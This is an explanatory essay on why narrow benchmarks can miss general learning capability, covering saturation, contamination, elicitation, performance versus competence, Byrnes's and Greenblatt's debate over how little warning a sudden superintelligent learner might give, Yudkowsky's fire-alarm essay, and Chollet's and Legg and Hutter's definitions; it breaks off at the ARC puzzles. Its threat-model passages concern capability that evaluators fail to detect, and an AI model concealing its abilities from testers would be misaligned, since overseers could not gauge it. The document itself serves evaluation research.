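# Detecting general learning capability that narrow benchmarks fail to reveal

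## What general learning capability is and how a narrow benchmark can miss it

General learning capability is the ability to acquire skills across many kinds of task, including tasks nobody prepared the learner for. It differs from skill, which is the ability to do a particular task well now. A taxi driver who has worked in one city for twenty years will reach almost any address there faster than a newcomer. But if the newcomer can learn an unfamiliar city in a month and the driver would need five years, the newcomer is the better learner, and a race across town on the first day would not show this.

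Chess and Go programs illustrate the same point in artificial intelligence. They beat people, yet "they can't go and learn English", as Greg Kamradt put it in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems generalise. Most tests measure skill, but anyone who wants to know what a system might do after more training, or in a job its makers never thought of, needs to know how well it learns.

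Researchers disagree about which of the two to call general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted the rival definitions by what each one counts as an achievement. Some are based on task performance, some on a profile of mental abilities compared with that of an educated adult, and one, from the AI researcher François Chollet, on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that it met the performance definition but not the other two. One author did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer systems, although the definitions would still be based on different things.

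### How developers train and test a language model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so the scores of different systems can be compared. GSM8K, for example, consists of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. A benchmark is narrow when it covers only one or a few skills.

Many of the systems now given such tests are language models, programs that predict text using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are usually made. In pretraining, developers feed the model a huge body of text, often trillions of words and word fragments, and the model predicts each next fragment from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly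 to make the correct continuations more probable. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, and they usually train it on human preferences as well. Ordinary testing begins only after this training. The tester types in a question (the prompt) and the model produces an answer, while the parameters stay unchanged.

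A model with frozen parameters can still learn from material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and leaves the last translation blank, the model fills it in. The gain disappears with the prompt, unless somebody pastes the material into the next one. In continual learning, the system learns during use and carries what it has learned from one task to the next. One obstacle is that training on a new task can erase what the system learned from an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Some developers therefore leave the parameters unchanged and have the model write and consult external notes.

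It is unclear how much in-context learning counts as learning. Van Duijn and colleagues say that the examples in a prompt select or activate knowledge already stored in the model. With the French words, for instance, a model trained on a lot of French needs only a hint about what the tester wants. Examples that do only this are a form of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra computation or further training to bring out what a model can do. To see whether a model can learn something new, a tester needs material that the model cannot have seen before.

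### Four ways of missing the ability

A narrow benchmark can miss general learning capability because its questions are too hard or too easy to separate systems, because it allows no time to learn, because it rewards specialists, or because the tester's method fails to bring out the ability.

Difficulty is the simplest of these. If every system scores near 100 per cent, or every system scores near zero, the scores carry almost no information about which is the better learner. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is across 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divided it by the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions, n:

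R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is near 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are well separated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more).

That count depends heavily on the formula's use of √n where textbook statistics would divide by n, which treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. For a 1,000-question test with a top score of 92 per cent and a fifth-highest score of 90, their formula gives an index of about 0.93, which they class as very high. Dividing by n instead lowers the index to about 0.09, which they class as low. When they tried n across their benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per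 cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The ranking therefore looks sound, but "nearly half" is a rough figure.

The same index can also be high when scores cluster near the bottom of the scale. Scores of 4 and 2 per cent on that test give an index of about 0.80. Akhtar and colleagues warn that such a cluster does not mean the task is solved, and note that a new kind of model may later spread the scores out again. For measuring learning ability, clustering at the bottom may be a worse problem than clustering at the top, because a system that would master the task after ten examples and one that never would can both score 2 per cent.

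Most benchmarks also leave no room for learning. Kamradt calls a test "stateless" when it consists only of a question and an answer, and points out that such a test cannot measure exploration or planning. It cannot show continual learning either. If the tester resets the system after every question, a system that would have done far better on the hundredth question than on the first gets the same score as one that would not have improved at all.

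Even a little preparation can change a test result. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues that compared people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a distant subject. The people did better. Lampinen noticed that they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The models had probably learned the grammar in pretraining, so the examples may have clarified the task more than taught the grammar. Still, the original study gave only the people a chance to practise and reported the difference as one of ability.

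A narrow benchmark can also rank a specialist above a more general system. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) imagine engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer decides in advance to prioritize handball and badminton, and the resulting robot excels at both but fails at polo. Another designs for all three sports. Suppose, using invented scores, that the tuned robot gets 95 in handball, 95 in badminton and 20 in polo, while the general one gets 80 in each. On a benchmark of handball and badminton, the tuned robot leads by an average of 95 to 80, but with polo included, the general robot leads by 80 to 70. Similarly, fine-tuning often lets a small language model beat a much larger general one on a specific task, according to van Duijn and colleagues. A buyer who needs only that task should choose the small model, but its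 higher score isn't evidence that it learns better.

Dhar and colleagues would deal with this by defining generality as expected performance over a whole population of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[ f_M(t) ]

Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is the probability of meeting each task. They add that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average can fail in different places, one on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. This improves on a two-sport benchmark, but it measures the breadth of the skills a system has when tested. A system whose developers trained it on every sport in turn would score as well as one that could pick up a new sport unaided.

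Finally, the tester may ask in the wrong way. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method showed the model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better English. The other compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better when tested the second way. Some could track grammar but had trouble with the added demand of answering a question about it.

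Too little computation can have the same effect. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation as many times as the tester chooses before it answers. In one test item, somebody putting glow sticks into jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

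*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists ways for testers to avoid such failures. They include prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools such as a programming language, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The paper cites research in which such techniques improved results about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Some of these techniques were discovered late. Researchers worked out only around 2022 that prompting a model for intermediate steps sharply raised its arithmetic scores. A low score therefore depends on the methods that testers knew at the time.

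### The opposite error

A benchmark can also make a system look more general than it is. The best-known cause is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated score may reflect memory of the answers. Models are pretrained on a large share of the public internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers, and companies often do not disclose their training data. Developers can also train a model for the style of a benchmark without showing it the questions, which has a similar but milder effect.

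A system may also score well by using a shortcut. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that successfully classified skin cancers from photographs but relied partly on whether a ruler appeared in the picture, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Familiar material can also inflate a score. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4, a 2023 model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely English sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A test made up of ordinary sentences would have overstated how well the model had mastered the cipher. Newer reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though van Duijn and colleagues report that the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

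Both errors can occur in a single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic checks to test whether models can repair real software. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working repairs, so scores understated the models' ability. It also reported that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant software was in the models' training data, which inflates them.

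A tester who tries hard to avoid one error can make the other more likely. For example, the tester might choose between giving a system little help with a strict pass mark and giving it plenty of help (examples, tools, many attempts, extra training) with a lenient one.

| | The system is a general learner | The system is not a general learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help, strict pass mark** | It may fail: a missed capability | It fails, correctly |
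| **Much help, lenient pass mark** | It passes, correctly | It may pass because the help supplied the skill: false credit |

Moving from the upper row to the lower one reduces missed capabilities but increases false credit. Testers can ease this trade-off by trying out their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and scoring the system on another, so that the help does not give away the answers. They can also use a held-out test, which its makers keep private so that nobody can train a system on it. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones, but their sample had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. Saturation is also a different problem from contamination, so privacy may well protect against memorised answers even if it does not keep a test difficult.

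### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long distinguished performance, which is what somebody does on a given occasion such as a test, from competence, which is the underlying capacity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows English. Similarly, babies know that things fall, but poor control of their hands makes them drop their favourite toys as if they didn't. When researchers showed babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones because they had expected them to fall.

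Sometimes the ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. That failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than chimpanzees' inability to speak.

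Because it is contentious to say that a machine has knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can keep a language model's performance below its competence: the extra task demands and shortages of computation already described, and interference inside the network. As an example of interference, researchers found that small models trained on a form of arithmetic could already have a general method while memorised answers still spoiled their results.

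Any failure can be blamed on conditions that were not ideal, so a claim of hidden competence deserves little weight unless whoever makes it names an obstacle that somebody can remove. For example, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles about sequences of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models did badly without a tool for running code. The two groups disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or a separate skill that the test also requires. Millière and Rathkopf would settle this by asking whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that produce its successes, which requires examining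 the model's internal workings. An easier check is to supply the tool and test again, as Nim's teachers did with signs.

Researchers have proposed more direct ways to measure a language model's competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) would treat the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared several kinds of measurement and found that models' linguistic competence exceeded their performance on tasks. Fine-tuning on instructions improved performance but left competence largely unchanged, so the base model already had most of the ability. Any measurement taken inside a model needs careful interpretation because, as van Duijn and colleagues caution, information that a researcher can decode from a network's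 activity may play no part in what the network does.

All of these cases except Nim's concern abilities that a system already has. Test scores are less direct evidence of the ability to learn. Firestone rightly says that English speakers who do not understand Mandarin lack the knowledge and are not merely failing to show it. No change of prompt or answer format would reveal any Mandarin in them. Yet most of them could learn it, and they would get the same score on a Mandarin test as a creature that could not. A test can therefore miss an ability that it fails to bring out, or one that the system does not have yet but could readily gain.

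Several kinds of evidence might reveal general learning capability: theoretical arguments, tests that require new learning, batteries of cognitive tests, expert judgement, statistics across many benchmarks, and how accurately a model predicts text. Elicitation experiments, studies of how a system learns and what happens inside it, and the public research record can add to this evidence.

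## Theoretical arguments about whether a general learner would show itself early

Testers can catch a general learner in time only if there is a period when its ability is noticeable but not yet far beyond their own. If ability grows gradually, even crude tests will detect it as long as testers keep repeating them. If a system could go from looking useless to outperforming everyone within months, testers would need methods that work on systems that still look useless. Estimates of how long the warning period would last rely on theory, analogy and the history of other technologies.

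### Byrnes's case for a short warning

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, thinks the warning would be very short. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains, but he expects a different kind of AI to do so. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, steep rise in an AI system's ability.) He states his belief about language models without defending it in the post, but argues for the rest step by step.

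The argument starts with the human brain. The instructions for building one have to fit in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design, without modification, let people develop farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. If he is right, a compact general learning algorithm exists and somebody could discover it.

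Language models became useful by another route, which Byrnes calls imitation. A model trained on human text learns what people write in a given situation and writes similar things in similar situations, so it is useful long before it could have worked those things out for itself. People learn from each other differently. When they hear something they don't understand, they usually ask what it means instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can even create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

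A learner that does not imitate has no such head start. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any person takes little more. He expects the same in language and science, because whatever might keep the new learner from surpassing people would also keep it from doing intellectual work that language models can't already do. Until it does such work, few people will care about it. He compares it to probabilistic programming today, a field that beats a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic supporters but that most people ignore.

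Byrnes gives numerical estimates, though he is very unsure of them. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive result and superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models keep improving, has millions of person-years in the same gap. He expects 0 to 2 years between AI that is "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week. He guesses that one gaming graphics processor could train and run a human-level system, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². One commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000, and at that rate 2 × 10²² would cost about $13,000. Byrnes says the new kind of AI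 will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

These numbers follow from his belief in a simple core of intelligence and his opinions about what the brain computes, so they are not independent evidence. One reader objected that only intuition supported the controversial parts. His reasoning is more useful than the numbers because it implies that testers would get a warning only if partial versions of the new learner did something people notice.

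### Testing a system that keeps learning

Byrnes also raises a problem that would remain even if the warning were long. He imagines a superintelligence whose training included nothing about cryptocurrency. At first, it might be unable to answer a question on the subject. After a day of reading and playing with the code, it would know more than any human expert. The first result would accurately reflect what the system knew at the time, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a limit on what the system could do a week later.

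A low score for a language model with frozen parameters stands until somebody finds a better way to prompt the model or trains it further. A continual learner changes by itself, so the system in use on Friday differs slightly from the one tested on Monday. Better elicitation would not fix this, because it only brings out what a system can do at the time of the test.

The problem does not depend on Byrnes's theory of the brain, since it also arises, in a milder form, with any language model that keeps notes from one task to the next. Employers face it too. An accounting exam on the first day shows little about what a bright recruit will know in a year, which is one reason for probation periods. Testers could similarly give a system study materials and time, then test it repeatedly. That would measure how fast it learned those subjects over that period, but the system that learns fastest at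 first may not be ahead later.

Poor training conditions can hide a good learner too. Byrnes had argued that current theories of the cortex must be incomplete, because simulations built on them do nothing impressive. A commenter replied that even a correct simulation would do nothing impressive without the equivalent of a childhood, since a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of upbringing and the commenter knew of no brilliant feral children. Byrnes reworded the passage and agreed that the algorithm would need a suitable environment, though he thinks a simple virtual world plus internet access would probably be enough. If he is wrong about how easy that is, a researcher could build a good learning algorithm and discard it after testing it in a poor environment.

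### Would partial versions get noticed?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will transform the world gradually. According to Byrnes, Christiano argues that people rarely leave a hugely profitable breakthrough undiscovered for years, so if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes agrees that such breakthroughs are rare but offers exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Wheeled suitcases differ from AI, however, in that nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them.

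Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave what he considers a stronger version of this argument in the comments. He argues that somebody will have a worse version of the new AI before anyone has a complete one. Developers might combine this worse version with language models, and it would probably first work on an enormous cluster of computers. He expects that, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research, which would be hard to miss.

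They disagree largely about whether imitation can be added to the new kind of learner. Greenblatt thinks that nearly any approach can make some use of human data, and that developers would use it to get results sooner, so early versions would go through a stage of being useful but limited. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If a module in Alice's brain made her say whatever Bob says in the same situation, she would probably understand less, because she would no longer stop to ask what he meant. Byrnes agrees that predicting what Bob would say is helpful, but he distinguishes this from imitation. Greenblatt's position seems stronger, because developers need only find some way to benefit from human text, not necessarily the way language models do.

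Go provides some evidence for each side. By Greenblatt's reading of the published results, AlphaGo Zero, which also learned by playing itself, made an apparently sudden jump from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. But he estimates that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers adapted the program properly to each scale. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the human range, and some that relied on human games and rules of thumb played quite well along the way. Someone who checked on Go programs every year would have had years of warning that computers were getting good at the game, rather than the roughly one day available to someone who followed only AlphaGo Zero.

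Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If the algorithm combines, say, 20 innovations, a system with only some of them should already be useful. Byrnes replied that all the parts could be essential, yet a system might be no better than a language model until nearly all of them were in place. A third commenter compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through cruder machines that worked, but a half-finished copy of a modern one may not run at all.

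One reader hoped that general learners would "learn badly before they learn well", so that people could watch one improve and take the danger seriously. Byrnes agrees that they will learn badly at first, but he thinks this stage has already been under way for decades in work on toy models, and that hardly anyone is watching. He thinks that by the time such a system does something useful that language models can't do better and more cheaply, it will be almost superintelligent.

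On this argument, people could overlook a general learner even if tests could detect its ability. A system could have no commercial value and still learn a new game from far fewer examples than a language model needs. A test of skill-acquisition efficiency would detect this, while a comparison of the skills each system already has would not. But testers would have to examine obscure research systems, and few testers have any reason to do so.

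Greenblatt put the chance of a truly sudden case at about 3 per cent. By this he meant that a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This is narrower than Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt also thinks the enormous investment in AI is evidence for gradual progress, since the gradual view predicted it and the sudden view made almost no prediction about it. He thinks this favours the gradual view by about two to one, which would raise someone's confidence in that view from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent.

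### What the history of learning algorithms suggests

Several newer network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, but not much better. One of Byrnes's commenters listed RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based as examples, and concluded that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck could lie in the overall approach. Developers generally train these designs to predict text, as they do transformers, so the results provide little evidence about a learner that works differently.

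The transformer far surpassed the LSTM, the design it replaced, and the size of its lead depended on scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports experiments on the main innovations of those years, which could account for less than a tenfold gain at small scales. MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the total to innovations whose benefit grows with computation, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Anyone who had compared the two only in small experiments would have underestimated the transformer, and the same could happen with its successor.

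Byrnes used this research to answer Greenblatt. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to its training settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Other gains came from better data, ways of handling longer inputs, and fitting software to particular hardware, which eventually reaches a ceiling. He thinks this suggests that researchers get close to the best efficiency of a given approach fairly quickly, so a new kind of AI would not stay inefficient for many years. He calls this evidence weak, but thinks the case is stronger for the future learner he envisions, which would not depend on training data and would need so little computation that researchers could experiment much faster.

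Some estimates of progress are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that the computation needed to reach a particular level of ability falls about 60-fold a year in one analysis and 16-fold in another. These rates describe how fast developers catch up with what somebody has already achieved, which they can do partly with better data or by learning from a stronger model's output, so they do not contradict Byrnes's figure. They do affect how long a warning might last. Greenblatt expects an early version of the new AI to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. If rates like these carried over to a new kind of AI, that gap would close in about 20 months at 60-fold a year or about 30 months at 16-fold, so even Greenblatt's gradual path could be over in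 a couple of years.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks a change of approach might hardly show up as a break at all. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he addresses people who say that general AI must be far off because language models will never get there. He estimates the wait for the next big breakthrough with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. His figures fit the usual formula:

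P(T > t) = a / (a + t)

Here a is the number of years since the last breakthrough, T is the number of years until the next one, and P(T > t) is the chance of waiting longer than t years. Transformers arrived nine years before Alexander wrote, so the chance of another breakthrough on that scale within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25 per cent. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after just over five years. The formula also gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for a breakthrough on the scale of transformers and more than 48 years for one on the scale of deep learning. Alexander expects breakthroughs to come sooner than the formula implies because there are more researchers now, but one past interval is very little to base a forecast on.

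He also expects AI companies to avoid risky new approaches as long as larger language models keep getting better. If that stops, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have, after which progress will continue from where it left off. On ordinary benchmarks, the new approach would then look like an extension of a familiar trend. The companies' caution fits Byrnes's story, since it explains why a promising learner might go unexamined for years. But the prediction that progress will continue from where it left off assumes that the new learner will need the companies' data centres and will start from roughly the level language models have reached, and Byrnes denies both assumptions.

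### The mathematics results of 2026

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that imitation gives language models a "natural ceiling" of existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to improve AI much beyond it. AI has since exceeded that ceiling in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Where an AI system found the proof, it had no existing proof to copy.

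Byrnes had used one of these solved problems, the Riemann hypothesis, to show that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers remained unproved, despite a million-dollar prize, until a proof found with AI arrived in November 2026. His point still holds, because nobody could prove the hypothesis for more than a century and a half, and a powerful learning algorithm might also stay undiscovered that long. AI's broader results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with another of his predictions, that language models would help in the search for a new kind of AI only as search engines and programming libraries do. Systems that can settle famous open problems might well find new learning algorithms. Byrnes had said that he wasn't sure he would care if they did, because his concern is what happens after the discovery.

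In 2025, a reader anticipated this difficulty with Byrnes's argument. After the imitation stage, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that verifies proofs, the model can learn to solve problems that nobody has solved. Byrnes replied that his argument depended only on the weaker claim that imitation supplied nearly all of language models' power through 2024, though he stood by the stronger claim.

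He returned to the subject in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). One reader interpreted it as saying that a model can learn something from every fragment of text it imitates, whereas reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more text to teach it anything new. On this reading, reinforcement learning may mostly make the model better at choosing when to use methods it has already learned. Even if that is true, choosing well among known methods has been enough to solve problems that people had failed to solve. The premise about a ceiling therefore fails in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. It may hold better in fields where answers are hard to check quickly.

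Byrnes now describes the limit differently. He doubts that language models could keep building new concepts on other new concepts for years, because what they discover stays in the current input and does not become part of their stored knowledge. He thinks that millions of them, sealed off from new human data for thousands of years, would not develop science as people did. The mathematics results do not test this, since the models began with everything mathematicians had published.

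The results could mean either less warning or more. The more language models can do, the more a new kind of learner has to do before anyone prefers it, so it could stay obscure for longer and be closer to superintelligence by the time people notice it. But the results also make it more likely that language models will reach superintelligence first, and people have been watching those improve for years.

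### Why there may be no fire alarm

Even a long warning and a good test might not lead people to act. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on this problem by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*), opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

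Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not remember one that had turned out to be for a real fire. He predicts that nothing short of general AI itself will create this kind of common knowledge about general AI.

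The essay also claims that the evidence will remain ambiguous until very near the end. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought, and sceptics can draw the same conclusion about any task that is automated later. Even inventors have misjudged how close they were to succeeding. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.

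The claim about social response has held up well. Yudkowsky expected sceptics in the last years before general AI to point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, but in 2026 Alexander was still arguing with people who consider general AI too distant to worry about.

None of this shows that general learning ability cannot be measured. Whether a measurement persuades people is separate from whether it is accurate. Wright and Fermi were judging by how hard a problem felt, and neither had a way to measure how close they were to solving it. Deep Blue passed a test of a single skill, chess, and a test that required a system to learn something unfamiliar would be harder to dismiss.

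A measurement may also be useful without general agreement. Most of the students who sat alone did respond to the smoke, and a company or government agency that had decided beforehand what to do at a certain test result could likewise act while others were still arguing. In 2017 Yudkowsky was sceptical of proposals like this. He knew of no convincing account of which sign should count or how much time would be left after it, and he expected different people to propose completely different signs.

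## Tests that require a system to learn something new

The most direct way to test learning ability is to give a system new tasks and measure how well it learns them. The test's designer has to choose the tasks and account for what the system already knew. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition of intelligence handles these choices differently from François Chollet's. Chollet's definition led to the ARC puzzles, the best-known tests of this kind.

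### Two formal definitions

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment gives the agent a new observation and a reward. In one simple environment, two coins are tossed each round and the agent is rewarded for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If both coins are heavily biased towards heads, an agent that keeps count will learn to guess two and get more reward.

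The definition adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment and E is the set of all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^−K(μ), so each extra bit halves the weight. An expected reward of 0.8 in a 5-bit environment adds 0.8/32, or 0.025, to the agent's score, while a perfect result in a 15-bit environment adds only about 0.00003. A chess program would gain almost nothing from playing chess well, because the rules take far more than 15 bits to write down. To score highly, it would have to do well in many environments that nobody had prepared it for.

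Nobody can calculate this total, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, including some that may never stop, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as computable only asymptotically, so it does not easily yield a practical test. The total also depends on the choice of programming language, which can change how environments rank by simplicity.

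Even if somebody could calculate the total, it would count reward regardless of how the agent earned it. An agent that starts with the solution to an environment scores at least as well as one that has to find it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) includes that difference in its definition of intelligence. Chollet argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can reach any level of skill at a given task even if the system can't generalise at all. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds, and thinks a test should cover tasks that matter to people and compare systems with people.

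Chollet separates the learner from what it learns. During training, an intelligent system meets examples of a task, gets feedback and produces a "skill program", a frozen solution that then faces new examples on its own. For instance, an algorithm that trains game-playing networks is the intelligent system, and the network that comes out of one training run is the skill program. Without some of the subscripts, his measure of the system's intelligence is:

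I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · GD_{T,C} / (P_T + E_{T,C}) ]

The symbol θ_T is the level of skill that counts as success on task T, and ω_T is how much the tester values that task. C is a curriculum, meaning a sequence of training examples that brings the system to that level, and p_C is its probability. The fraction at the end compares how far the system had to generalise (GD) with the priors (P) and experience (E) it had to work with. Chollet measures all three against H(Sol), the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

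P_T = [ H(Sol) − H(Sol | start) ] / H(Sol)

GD_{T,C} = H(Sol | TrainSol, start) / H(Sol)

H(Sol | start) is the length of program still needed when the system's starting state is available, so P is the share of the solution that the system already contained. TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If it also solves the new examples, little remains to be worked out and GD is near 0. E is the total relevant information that the system received from the training examples.

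Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty (GD) of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge (P) of 0.1. If the first needs experience (E) of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9, the fraction GD/(P + E) is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for the second, which learned less efficiently. If a developer builds in the whole solution, the system has nothing left to generalise, so GD is 0 and the system scores 0.

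This formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, because every H in it is the length of a shortest program. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, objects that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism and that it is in a sense not even sound. It accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence, but expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to such efficiency. Chollet wanted a definition he could base a test on, and does not claim to have found the one true definition.

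### From the definition to the ARC puzzles

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one of the public puzzles, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, and the position of that cell decides the colour of the whole row in the output. Some invented examples show how a solver might reason:

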